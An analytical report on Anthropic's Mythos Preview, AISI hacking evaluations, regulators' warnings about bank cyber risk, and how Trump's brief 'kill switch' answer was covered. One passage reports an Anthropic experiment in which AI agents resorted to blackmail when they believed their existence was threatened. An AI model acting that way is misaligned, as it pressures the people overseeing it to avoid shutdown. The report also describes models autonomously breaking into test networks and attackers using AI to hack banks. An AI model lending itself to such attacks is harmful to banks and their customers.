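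On the other hand, Anthropic was giving up general sales of its best model, and AISI, which had nothing to sell, had independently found a step up. Logan Graham, who leads the testing of attacks for Project Glasswing at Anthropic, denied that the company was trying to hype one model. Within a year, he said, Mythos would "probably look quite dumb" beside newer models, and people should prepare for those. Anthropic's commercial motive was a good reason to check its claims, but the checks have confirmed too much to call them just "marketing hype". Even Marcus, who disputed that the threat was immediate, thought the demonstration proved the need to get "our regulatory and technical house in order".

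### How the doubts have fared

AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview in May. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the new version finished the range "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, up from three for the earlier version. It also finished "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, luck may explain part of the improvement on "The Last Ones".

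In the same post, AISI also measured progress by the length of hacking task a model could complete 80% of the time. It defined length as its estimate of how long a human expert would need, and used only its short tasks. In November 2025 it had estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026, every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat the faster trend by a wide margin. Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks, each estimated to take an expert at least eight hours, on every attempt, so the tests were too easy to show its limits. AISI did not know whether the two models' results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

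The sceptics were right that Mythos Preview would not be unique. GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, matching Mythos Preview's April score. Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, noted on 13 May that GPT-5.5 was generally available. The public could therefore use a model that AISI considered comparable, although with OpenAI's safeguards, about five weeks after Anthropic announced that it was holding Mythos Preview back.

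AISI then built a much harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The network followed many standard defensive practices, and this time AISI did not deliberately leave a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reported that the two OpenAI models had broken in without human help on every run they completed, 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI had spent five months building the range and expected it to last much longer. The five hours in the headline refers to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. Its median was 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168.

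The conditions of the test matter a good deal, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets them out:

- AISI switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public versions.
- Automated defences were running, but no security team was watching or responding.
- A set-up mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, so they in effect started with a foothold, though without any passwords.
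- The network was smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which meant less to search but also fewer ways in.
- The models had no internet access.

AISI nevertheless called the result "a floor, not a ceiling" and thought the models could probably do more. The evidence is much more worrying for a bank than it was in April, because good defences that nobody was watching did not stop these models. AISI still has not shown whether a model can succeed while people are trying to catch it. It also has not reported a result for any Anthropic model on Zero Energy, so the test does not show how dangerous Mythos Preview was in April. The test does make Newport's and Marcus's point about incremental progress less reassuring, since less than eight months of such progress separated the two results.

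Irregular, another outside evaluator, found clearer limits in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which tested the model on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

Evidence from real attacks arrived more slowly than the test results. On 3 November the NCSC said that the maintainers of the Linux kernel had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the agency announced "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. The attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The NCSC attributed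 the rise largely to hacking software already in wide circulation, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to AI services.

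## 7 to 14 April: the emergency meeting with bank chiefs and the fear for the financial system

On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called in the heads of some of the largest American banks to warn them about the model. Bartiromo brought up this meeting when she questioned Trump a week later.

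### The meeting at the Treasury

Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), published on Friday 10 April, reports that the group met on Tuesday at the Treasury's headquarters in Washington. That Tuesday was 7 April, and *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, gives the same date. The date can be unclear in published accounts, partly because trade journals reprinted the first reports on Monday 13 April without changing "this week". A reader of Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026), for example, could easily think that the meeting took place in the same week as Trump's interview.

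Five chief executives attended: Jane Fraser of Citigroup, Ted Pick of Morgan Stanley, Brian Moynihan of Bank of America, Charlie Scharf of Wells Fargo and David Solomon of Goldman Sachs. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase was invited but could not attend, according to CBS News' *Fed Chair Jerome Powell, Treasury's Bessent and top bank CEOs met*. His bank probably needed the warning least, since it was already a partner in Project Glasswing. Bessent and Powell arranged the meeting at short notice, but many of the executives were in Washington anyway for a meeting of the Financial Services Forum, which represents the biggest lenders.

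Most of what is known about the conversation comes from anonymous sources. They told Bloomberg that Bessent and Powell wanted the banks to understand the risks from Mythos and similar models and to take precautions. The officials did not describe any specific threat to a financial institution, according to Insurance Journal's *Wall Street Banks Try Out Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), a reprint of a second Bloomberg report. Neither Bloomberg nor Reuters reported any talk of shutting the model down.

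Powell's presence mattered because of the administration's dispute with Anthropic. Bessent was a member of Trump's cabinet, and his department had dropped the company's products a month earlier. That same week, a federal appeals court refused, for the time being, to suspend one of the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. If Bessent had called the meeting alone, the bankers might have seen it as part of the dispute. The Federal Reserve, however, sets its policy independently of the White House, and its examiners know the banks' operations well. Some of Bloomberg's sources said that Powell's participation signalled a concern about systemic risk, the danger that trouble at one or a few institutions spreads through the financial system. The choice of guests fits this reading, because regulators class all the banks at the meeting as systemically important. But this was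 the sources' interpretation, and the Federal Reserve declined to comment at the time.

Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, confirmed the meeting on Fox News on 10 April. He said Bessent and Powell had gone through the cyber risks with the bankers, and that there was "definitely a sense of urgency". He also said Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out". In its announcement, Anthropic had made a release conditional on better safeguards, not government approval.

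The Federal Reserve gave its own confirmation on 27 April, in a speech by Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision. In the published text, *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (Bowman, 2026), she called such discussions "extremely beneficial" for protecting the banking system.

### From old code to a run on a bank

None of the examples Anthropic published on 7 April involved a bank's own systems. The closest was a browser attack in which a hacker's website could read data from another site the victim had open, such as their bank's. The argument that Mythos threatened the banking system therefore relied on what experts knew about banks, and each step of it was more speculative than the last.

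Banks run modern tools on top of decades-old programs, a combination so complex that flaws can stay hidden for years. Reuters' *Analysis-AI-boosted hacks with Anthropic’s Mythos could have dire consequences for banks* (2026) quoted several experts on this problem on 13 April. TJ Marlin, who runs the security firm Guardrail Technologies, said that Mythos could examine such a system as a whole and uncover its hidden weaknesses. Costin Raiu, a veteran security researcher, said that such a model could easily find ways to break into old technology, such as some of IBM's systems. Both men work for companies that sell security, but their point agrees with what Anthropic had found in old open-source programs.

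Closed software written for the financial industry is harder to attack than open-source software, though, because attackers usually cannot read its code. The International Monetary Fund (IMF)'s *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026) listed this among the reasons for some reassurance, but the IMF expected the protection to erode quickly as AI skills spread and leaks occurred.

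Banks share a great deal of software. Naresh Raheja, a consultant who used to work for the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, told Reuters that many banks "use the same vendors and the same solutions". They rely on a narrow set of programs to sign up customers, check their identities and handle transactions, so an intruder with a working exploit for one of these programs could use it against many banks. Marlin called the possible result "potentially catastrophic at scale".

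IMF staff put most weight on this step. In *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) argued that AI was dangerous to finance mainly because it could find the same weakness at many institutions within a short time, and less because it might invent new kinds of attack. If one bank has to close its systems for a week, its competitors can take over some of its business, unless they have all had to close theirs too.

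Sharing software also weakens the incentive to look for flaws, because a bank that searches a common program pays for the search while every other user benefits. Firms may therefore search too little unless somebody coordinates the work, according to *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks.

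Once somebody has found a flaw and written a fix, each bank still has to install it. This is slow, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's memo, because a company needs a complete list of its devices and programs, enough trained people to test the fix, and a way of checking that it has reached every machine. Testing matters because a bad update can do as much damage as an attack. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world, including some at banks. The workload is also growing. Aldasoro and colleagues counted about ten new critical vulnerabilities a day in public records for 2022 to 2025, and almost 20 a day in the weeks after 1 April 2026. They warned that AI was only one possible reason, since there is also more software and more people are examining it.

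Trouble at one bank can then spread to others. Banks send each other enormous sums every day, and each plans its own payments assuming that the others' will arrive. If a large bank cannot send money, the banks waiting for it have to borrow or sell assets. If many sell at once, prices fall, and other holders of the same assets lose money too. Two accidents have already set off the early stages of this process, though neither led to a crisis. Adrian and colleagues point to failures in the Bank of England's payment system in 2023 and in the euro area's in February 2025, when technical trouble spilled over into core financial markets.

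The last step is a loss of confidence. Banks lend out or invest most of the money they take in, so no bank can repay all its depositors on the same day. Customers who hear that hackers have broken into their bank, or who cannot see their balances, may withdraw their money while they can. If enough do, even a sound bank can run out of cash. The evidence for this step is thin. In April 2024, IMF officials reported only "some evidence" of runs after cyberattacks, and only at smaller banks, according to Central Banking's *IMF officials warn cyber risks are growing*. A central bank can lend to a sound bank that is short of cash, which should stop many such runs. But depositors are harder to reassure if the attackers have damaged the records of who owns what.

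### The race between an exploit and a fix

A small example shows why speed matters so much in this argument. All the figures in it are invented.

Suppose 20 banks use the same program to check customers' identities. On day 0, its maker publishes a fix for a serious flaw. Five banks install the fix on day 3, ten on day 10, and the five with the oldest systems on day 20. Meanwhile, attackers study the fix to find the flaw and write an exploit. A bank is exposed from the day the exploit works until it installs the fix. One bank exposed for one day counts as one bank-day.

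| Exploit ready | Fixes installed | Most banks exposed at once | Total exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 15 | Days 3, 10 and 20 | 5 | 25 bank-days |
| Day 1 | Days 3, 10 and 20 | 20 | 195 bank-days |
| Day 1 | All on day 3 | 20 | 40 bank-days |

In the first row a skilled person needs 15 days to write the exploit, and by then only the five slowest banks are exposed, for five days each. In the second row an AI model writes it in one day. The banks install the fix as quickly as before, but their total exposure is almost eight times as high. If they all install it on day 3, they remove most of the extra exposure, but all 20 are still open to attack at the same time for two days, which is what worries people responsible for the whole system.

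Exposure does not always lead to a break-in, since a bank's other defences may still stop the attacker, but the example assumes that the maker knew about the flaw. With a zero-day, attackers can start before a fix exists, and until it does, banks cannot reduce their exposure by installing updates faster. If defenders find the flaw first, the maker can prepare the fix in secret, and attackers get no clue to the flaw until the fix is released. Project Glasswing was meant to give defenders that advantage.

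Attackers have another advantage that the example leaves out. Aldasoro and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one way in, so a defender has to protect every system all the time. They estimated that a full attack would use about 100 million tokens and cost $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos Preview, or $50 to $100 with the cheapest models. These figures cover only computing, and a cheap model might not succeed. Mythos Preview itself usually failed to finish AISI's undefended range within the same number of tokens, so attacking a real bank would probably cost more.

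### Banks as users of Mythos

The officials at the Treasury also encouraged the banks to run Mythos on their own systems and fix the problems it found. By 10 April, Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley had joined JPMorgan in testing it, according to Bloomberg's *Wall Street Banks Try Out Anthropic’s Mythos as US Urges* (2026). The administration was thus asking banks to use a product from Anthropic, the company Trump had ordered federal agencies to drop.

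The bank chiefs were fairly calm in public. Solomon told analysts on 13 April that Goldman was "supplementing" its defences, according to Bloomberg's *Goldman Is Using Mythos, Working With Anthropic on Cyber Risks* (2026). Later that week, Dimon said the model "shows a lot of vulnerabilities that need to be fixed", and Pick called AI "our friend". The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* reported both remarks.

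Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026) described the early results on 12 May, again citing anonymous sources. Mythos was finding hundreds to thousands of flaws that the banks ranked as low to moderate. Because the model was very good at combining several minor flaws into a serious one, the banks could no longer leave the minor ones for later. They were fixing some flaws within days that might previously have waited weeks. Two sources said the extra work could lead banks to take systems offline more often, though one added that banks would try to keep the disruption small. A senior bank regulator said Mythos was as powerful as expected.

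This is better evidence than the April warnings that Mythos could find weaknesses in banks, because it comes from banks' own systems. It is weaker evidence that an outsider could have done the same, since the banks could give the model access that a criminal would lack.

According to Reuters' sources, smaller banks lacked the money and computing power to join in easily, though the large banks were passing on some of their findings. The restriction that kept Mythos from criminals also excluded most of the banks that might need it, and Bowman said that banks of all sizes had expressed concern about access. IBM had argued on 9 April that giving the model to more companies and researchers would make everyone safer.

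### Central banks and the IMF

Regulators outside the United States reacted within days. The Bank of Canada met the country's main banks on 10 April and discussed Mythos, among other topics. The Bank of England put the model on the agenda of a standing group where it discusses such risks with financial firms, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic’s Mythos With Banks* (2026).

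Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the international Financial Stability Board, warned about Mythos in New York on 14 April, the day Fox Business taped its interview with Trump. Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026) quoted him as saying that Anthropic might have found a way to "crack the whole cyber risk world open". He said that the model, like the events in the Gulf, was a new challenge for central bankers, and that regulators had to work out quickly what it meant.

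Finance ministers and central bankers were in Washington that week for the spring meetings of the IMF and the World Bank. They had expected to talk about the Middle East, government debt and private lending, but Mythos dominated many conversations. Dan Katz, the IMF's deputy head and formerly Bessent's chief of staff, spoke of "immense risks" to cybersecurity. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, praised Anthropic as a responsible company but said the technology could be "really bad" in the wrong hands. She did not think any system of rules existed to deal with it. Bailey thought timing was a problem, because regulators may aim at the wrong thing if they act too early and lose control if they act too late.

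Many of the people giving these warnings had not been able to try the model. A senior European banker said the danger was obviously serious if Anthropic's claims were true, "but it is too early to know".

British officials soon sounded more confident. On 22 April the Bank of England's group with the industry declared the sector "prepared", according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). That judgement is hard to assess because British banks had not yet tested their systems with Mythos. They still had no access on 29 May, as Bailey said in Reuters' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says*. On 15 May, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the Bank of England and the Treasury issued a joint statement. They judged that the best AI models could already do more than a skilled human attacker, faster and more cheaply. They told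 firms to fix flaws more quickly and prepare to recover from attacks, but added no new requirements.

The IMF published the fullest version of the argument on 7 May and expanded it in June. It warned that extreme losses from a cyberattack could leave banks short of funding, raise doubts about their solvency and disrupt wider markets. Its staff had not tested Mythos and relied largely on Anthropic and AISI for their account of it, but this does not weaken their case much, because Adrian and colleagues treated Mythos as one example of a broader trend. They expected some attacks to succeed whatever banks did, so they recommended dividing networks into sections, limiting what each user can reach, and practising recovery. The IMF also doubted that holding back a model could replace these measures for long.

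### Attacks on banks since April

No bank is publicly known to have suffered a breach in which the attackers used Mythos Preview. This is only moderately reassuring, because few organisations had the model, so criminals had little chance to use it, and victims often cannot tell which tools an intruder used. Treasury officials had also worried about similar models that would come later.

Attacks with other AI tools have since reached banks. In South Korea, intruders broke into at least seven financial institutions and exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people. Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, called the attacks, which came to light on 30 September, the first known case of AI agents hacking the financial sector. South Korean officials suspected a Chinese security tool called Artex AI. Pape (2026), in *AI-linked hacks hit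 Korean banks through loan-agent sites*, reported that the attackers got in through indirect routes, including loan agents' websites, and that the failures appeared to be in ordinary security. The case supports the warnings about weak suppliers and less skilled attackers. But the reported damage was stolen data, such as customers' incomes and borrowing histories, which is much less serious than a breakdown in payments or a run on the banks.

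In the autumn, Holmes's *How Bank Hackers Got Claude to Do Their Dirty Work* described hackers who had used AI models to automate attacks on banks. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) reported a November warning from India's cybersecurity agency that AI-assisted attackers were abusing companies' normal business procedures to trigger unauthorised payments.

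## 14 and 15 April: what Trump was asked and what he answered

Bartiromo interviewed Trump on the afternoon of Tuesday 14 April, when the bank chiefs' meeting had been in the news for four days. Fox Business showed the interview the next morning on *Mornings with Maria*, which investingLive's *Heads up for Trump interview at 6am US Eastern time Wednesday* (2026) listed for 6 to 9 a.m. Eastern time. The fullest record is *TRANSCRIPT* (2026), which Senate Democrats posted, but the text comes from the transcription service CQ Factbase. It marks the commercial breaks, so it seems to follow the broadcast and would omit anything Fox cut from the tape.

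### A conversation mostly about Iran

Bartiromo had already interviewed Trump on Sunday, on her other programme, where he talked about the war with Iran, election fraud and NATO, according to The Daily Beast's *Fox Wraps Trump Interview as He Spirals on War Mess*. On Tuesday she began with his blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. They went on to discuss oil at $92 a barrel, the stock market, a spending bill, the border, tax refunds and a letter from the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. AI takes up roughly 8% of the transcript. The kill-switch exchange comes about four-fifths of the way through, between discussions of the Federal Reserve and the midterm elections.

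The early coverage reflected those proportions. Bartiromo's teaser and the headline of ABC News' *Trump says in interview he views war with Iran* (2026) were both about the war. The network's own article, Fox Business' *Trump threatens to fire Powell, blasts Fed leadership as ‘incompetent’*, left out his answers about AI and the banks. Fox Business' descriptions of the video clips mentioned AI only as a "race with China", with no reference to a kill switch.

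### China first

Before AI came up, Bartiromo said the FBI had recently reported a major cyberattack attributed to China, and asked what response Trump was considering. "We do it to them," he said, adding that the Chinese did it to the United States and that it had been like that for a long time. When she asked whether he would let the matter go, he said he would address things, "but, you know, it is what it is". Neither of them connected the attack with AI, but Trump would probably have answered differently if he had come to the interview worried about a new age of hacking.

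After a commercial break, Bartiromo said that China wanted to beat America at everything "from space to AI". Trump replied that America wanted to beat China too. When she said she wanted to ask him about AI, he repeated his point, and she asked instead whether America would win.

"Well, we're leading in AI because of me," Trump said. He explained that AI companies need enormous amounts of electricity, and that he had told them to build their own power plants because the public grid could not cope. He recalled telling Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, "congratulations, you're in the electric business". Then he moved on to the economy and Iran. He did not mention any danger from AI, and Bartiromo had not yet asked about one.

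She may have meant to bring up the banks at this point, since she had said she had a question about AI but barely got to ask it. She didn't try again until after they had discussed NATO, British windmills, Italy and Greenland.

### "Not systemic, we'll work it out"

She asked Trump about AI, citing reports that Bessent and Powell had "called an emergency meeting with the major banks" because of a risk from "the anthropic model" (the transcript's spelling). She said the worry was that "bad actors" could hack into the banks faster than the banks could respond, and asked, "Do you see this as a systemic threat?"

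Mythos first came up here, though neither speaker ever named it. The Treasury meeting had been about Mythos, so there is no real doubt that Bartiromo meant that model. Her version was a little stronger than Bloomberg's original report, which referred to "possible future risks". She described only the danger of misuse, with criminals using a model to break into banks. She had so far not mentioned AI agents or an AI system acting against its owners' wishes.

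Trump answered, "Not systemic, we'll work it out," without saying who would work it out or how. He then turned to the billions, "even trillions", of dollars that AI was bringing into the country. He said AI had "some bad aspects" but mostly good ones, especially in medicine, where it would find cures that people would never have found before. Then he said twice that "we have to be careful with it", adding that this was true of everything else.

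Trump then called Bessent "great" and Powell "a disaster". His reason for criticizing Powell was that he was spending more than $3 billion on renovating the Federal Reserve's buildings. Bartiromo then asked about Kevin Warsh, Trump's choice to replace Powell, and about the criminal investigation of Powell. Trump refused to drop the investigation and said he would fire Powell if he didn't leave on time.

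Bartiromo had mentioned two officials and Anthropic, but Trump gave his opinion only of the officials. He had called Anthropic "out-of-control" less than seven weeks earlier. The transcript doesn't show why he passed over the company. He may not have wanted to reopen that quarrel on television, or he may have been more interested in Powell.

### The kill-switch question

Bartiromo began, "On the AI thing," but Trump interrupted to talk about Thom Tillis, the Republican senator holding up Warsh's confirmation. A few exchanges later she tried again, "just to close the loop on AI", and asked whether, in a worst-case scenario, this could be the kind of technology that "undermines confidence in the banking system".

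Trump answered, "Yeah, probably," but said it could also allow "greatness in the banking system" and make the system safer and more secure.

Bartiromo had first asked Trump whether he saw a systemic threat, and now asked what could happen if everything went badly. His two answers seem to conflict, because a general loss of confidence in banks would be a systemic threat, but he could have thought such a loss was possible and still expected to avoid it. The word "probably" doesn't fit that explanation very well, though he may have used it loosely to mean that a loss of confidence was conceivable.

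Bartiromo then asked whether the government should have some kind of safeguards. Without waiting for a reply, she added, "Should there be a kill switch for some of these AI agents?"

"There should be but let me say we're leading in AI," Trump replied. He said the lead over China was large, that "we're building plants that nobody ever imagined before", and that AI was going to be "tremendous" and "bigger than the internet". He acknowledged that "there are always difficulties when you're at this stage of something". He then returned to banking, which she had mentioned, and said AI could also make it "much bigger, much safer, much more efficient".

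That was Trump's whole answer, and three of its 71 words were about a kill switch. Bartiromo then asked whether the Republicans would lose seats in the House.

### What he agreed to

Trump's wording suggests that he was answering the second question. "There should be" matches "Should there be a kill switch", whereas the natural reply to "should government have some safeguards?" would be "it should" or "yes". But people are less careful about grammar when they speak, and he may have been agreeing with both in general. Reuters treated the two as a single question about safeguards, with the kill switch as an example.

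The difference affects what Trump can be said to have endorsed. Bartiromo mentioned the government only in the question about safeguards. When she asked about a kill switch, she didn't say who should hold it, so a person could answer yes while thinking of a button at an AI company, a bank or the Treasury. She limited the switch to "some of these AI agents" but didn't say which.

The word "these" is also puzzling, because nobody had mentioned AI agents before. Bartiromo had been asking about criminals with a powerful model, and now she asked about stopping software that acts by itself. Her programme's "AI week", which ran days later, suggests what she may have had in mind. According to Fox Business' summary, *From rogue AI blackmailing humans to condensing school days*, one guest, Betsy Atkins of Google Cloud's advisory board, described an Anthropic experiment in which AI agents resorted to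 blackmail when they believed their existence was threatened. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wanted an "emergency brake" on AI that controls infrastructure, and Logan Graham of Anthropic discussed Mythos and software flaws. Bartiromo was evidently interested in the dangers of both hacking and disobedient machines, and she moved from one to the other in the Trump interview without saying so.

Nearly everything specific in the discussion of risk came from her.

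| Idea | Who brought it up | What Trump did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's model | Bartiromo | Did not mention it |
| A systemic threat to banks | Bartiromo | Rejected it |
| A loss of confidence in banks | Bartiromo, as a worst case | Accepted it, with "probably" |
| Government safeguards | Bartiromo | Gave no separate answer |
| A kill switch for some AI agents | Bartiromo | Accepted it in three words |
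| Being careful with AI | Trump | Said it twice, without details |
| AI making banks safer | Trump | Said it in two answers |

### Was it a call for a policy?

The Future of Life Institute, which had asked the White House for compulsory off-switches a year before, treated Trump's answer as support for a kill switch. The day after the broadcast, it published a statement titled *FLI’s President and CEO on Trump’s support for an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026), and it wrote in its newsletter that Trump "endorses" the idea.

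This view has some merit, because "there should be" is a statement about what ought to happen, and Trump did not soften it. Earlier in the interview, when Bartiromo asked whether he could put his voter-identification bill into the spending package, he said "we'll certainly look at it". He could have said the same about a kill switch. He also did not agree with everything she put to him. He had rejected the word "systemic", and when she suggested that ending the investigation might be the easiest way to get rid of Powell, he refused.

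When he discussed the kill switch, Trump named no agency, law or company, and he did not say that he would do anything. At most, he expressed an opinion that the government, or somebody, should have one. He was more specific in the same interview about policies he had adopted, describing each rule and who had to obey it. He said he had told AI companies, "if you want to build it, you have to build your own power," and that he had put a 100 percent tariff on Chinese cars.

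### Was he just agreeing with the question?

Bartiromo's question was quite leading. She first spent two questions establishing that AI might endanger the banks, then asked whether there should be a way to stop "some" AI agents. Because she said "some", Trump could have said no only by maintaining that no AI agent should have an off-switch, which hardly anybody believes.

He also reused her wording in his reply, changing "should there be" to "there should be". He had done much the same a moment earlier, when she asked about "the kind of technology that" undermines confidence and he answered with the kind of technology that allows greatness. Both times, he then turned to something he preferred to talk about.

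When she asked him about digital currency in February 2024, Trump raised the danger of AI himself. The Washington Times reported that he called it "so scary" and said "there's no real solution". In April 2026 he volunteered only that one had to be careful, as with everything else.

The main difficulty for this reading is that Trump was willing to contradict Bartiromo. He rejected "systemic", so he could have rejected "kill switch" too. However, he had a clear interest in both of his refusals. A president doesn't want to tell investors that the banks are in danger, and he had been attacking Powell for a long time. He lost nothing by agreeing that some AI agents should have an off-switch. His agreement could still have been sincere, but it isn't evidence that he had thought about kill switches before she mentioned them.

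### Was he mainly reassuring the audience?

Trump answered all three of Bartiromo's questions about the risks by briefly admitting a problem and then talking for longer about the benefits. He said that AI had bad aspects but mostly good ones, and that it could probably undermine confidence in the banks but could also make them greater. He said there should be a kill switch, "but let me say we're leading in AI".

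Unlike the other two readings, this one explains the rest of the 71 words. Trump's next point, the size of the lead over China, makes sense if he heard the question as a criticism of AI and wanted to defend the industry, but would be strange if he wanted to call for a kill switch. His last sentence also fits, because he returned to banking, the subject of her previous question, and told viewers again that AI would make it safer. He seems to have been thinking about whether people would worry about their banks, and perhaps hardly at all about agents.

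His later statements support the same reading. In PBS's *Trump explains why he postponed signing AI executive order*, from May, he said he had put off signing the order because he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Boak (2026), in *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*. He could have changed his mind after April, so these statements cannot settle what he meant at the time. But he had already claimed in his April answer that the US was leading China, directly after the three words that people remembered.

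Trump was probably doing what the last two readings describe, agreeing to a modest proposal that Bartiromo had worded for him and using the rest of his answer to reassure her viewers about AI and the banks. He did say yes, so supporters of a kill switch could fairly quote him. But he gave no reason for agreeing, and he went on to discuss the risk to the banks, which Bartiromo had raised because of Mythos.

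## 15 to 30 April: how the press tied the remark to Mythos

The first reports on the interview were mostly about Iran and Trump's threat to fire Powell. Bloomberg had broken the story of the bank chiefs' meeting five days earlier, so it had particular reason to notice his answers about AI, but its *Trump Threatens to Fire Powell If He Doesn’t Exit Fed* (2026) also led with Powell. Much of the later coverage of the kill switch seems to be based on one short story by Reuters, which supplies reports to other news outlets.

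### The Reuters story

On 15 April, Reuters published a story by Doina Chiacu and Susan Heavey under the headline "Trump backs government AI safeguards in banking system, acknowledges risks". In the third of six paragraphs, Reuters reported that Trump had said "There should be" on whether the government should have some safeguards on AI technology, which it described as a "kill switch".

The reports quoted Trump accurately but merged Bartiromo's two questions into one. In their version, the government has a switch that applies to AI technology in general instead of "some of these AI agents". A switch that broad would give the government great power over the economy.

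The headline confines the safeguards to the banking system, but Bartiromo's question did not. She had just been talking about banks, so the headline was a reasonable guess at what she meant.

Chiacu and Heavey also put a full stop after "There should be", though Trump went on, "but let me say we're leading in AI". Reporters often cut quotations like this, and the missing words don't take back his agreement, but they show how quickly he changed the subject. Reuters partly made up for the cut by mentioning his optimism about AI and banking in the first paragraph and quoting it in the second, so readers would not have mistaken him for an opponent of AI.

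The story is more misleading about how worried Trump was. Reuters reported that he answered "Yeah, probably" when asked whether AI could undermine confidence in the banking system. It left out that Bartiromo had asked about "a worst-case scenario" and that Trump had already told her the threat was "not systemic". In the full exchange, he sounds like someone who expects the banks to cope but admits that things could go badly. The omissions make him seem to think that AI may well damage trust in the banks, and they make the kill switch look like his remedy.

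### How Mythos got into the story

Chiacu and Heavey mentioned Mythos in the fifth paragraph, writing that Trump's comments "came after" cybersecurity experts had warned that week about what the model could do to banks. They took most of this sentence from the opening of the analysis Reuters had published two days earlier. Both versions contain the phrase "supercharge complex cyberattacks" and mention the banks' "legacy technology systems".

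On 15 April Reuters reused its earlier background material with one change. On 13 April it had attributed the warning to "the company and cybersecurity experts". Now it mentioned only the experts, and added that Anthropic had declined to comment on what they said. A reader new to the subject could have concluded that outsiders were accusing Anthropic of something it would not discuss, when the company had raised the alarm itself.

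Bartiromo's earlier question about "the anthropic model" was a much better reason for Reuters to mention Mythos. Chiacu and Heavey left that question out, so their readers learned that Mythos was in the news that week but not that it had come up in the conversation. In the transcript, a long exchange about Powell separates the question from the kill switch remark, so a reporter in a hurry might easily have treated them as unrelated.

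Chiacu and Heavey had room for the context they omitted. They could have written that Bartiromo, after asking about Anthropic's model and the banks, asked whether some AI agents should have a kill switch, and that Trump said there should be but quickly added that America was leading in AI. That would have been shorter than their two sentences about the kill switch and Mythos and kept everything that mattered.

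### Business Today turns a question round

The Indian magazine Business Today rewrote the story on 16 April and credited Reuters for the interview. Its headline, *AI makes banking "better, safer and more secure": US President Donald Trump* (2026), presents as fact something Trump had mentioned as a possibility. He had said that AI "could also be" the kind of technology that makes banking better, safer and more secure.

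Business Today also misreported the banking question, which gave Trump's answer nearly the opposite meaning. It said he replied "Yeah, probably" when asked whether AI could be trusted for the banking system, but Bartiromo had asked whether AI could undermine confidence in that system. The rest of the article still shows signs of the original question. The next sentence begins "But he also added", which makes no sense if both of his statements favoured AI. Two paragraphs later, the article mentions concerns that the technology might undermine the systems it was meant to secure, without attributing them to anyone.

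The magazine never used the phrase "kill switch" and wrote instead that Trump supported giving governments the means to control AI, or even turn it off, as a protection against "risks or misuse". He had not mentioned governments or misuse. A careful reader of the Reuters story might have worked out that he had agreed to somebody else's suggestion, but the magazine's paraphrase reads like a summary of a considered view.

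Business Today next linked the remark to Mythos, again by timing, saying it "came after growing concerns" about the model. It described Mythos as a cybersecurity model, although Anthropic had presented it as a general model whose hacking skills came from better coding. It also reported that Anthropic was in talks with the Trump administration about Mythos. This was relevant background, but placing it next to the kill-switch remark could suggest that Trump was speaking from what Anthropic had told his officials. Nothing he said to Bartiromo shows that he knew about those talks.

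Teluguz's *Donald Trump Flags AI Risks in Banking, Backs Safeguards* makes the same mistake about trust, reporting Trump as saying that AI "could likely be trusted in banking". Its wording about controlling or shutting down AI is also very close to Business Today's. Two writers are unlikely to have made the same error independently, so one probably copied the other, or both used the same faulty summary. The Teluguz article also says Trump "emphasized" that governments should keep the power to shut AI down, though he said only three words about it.

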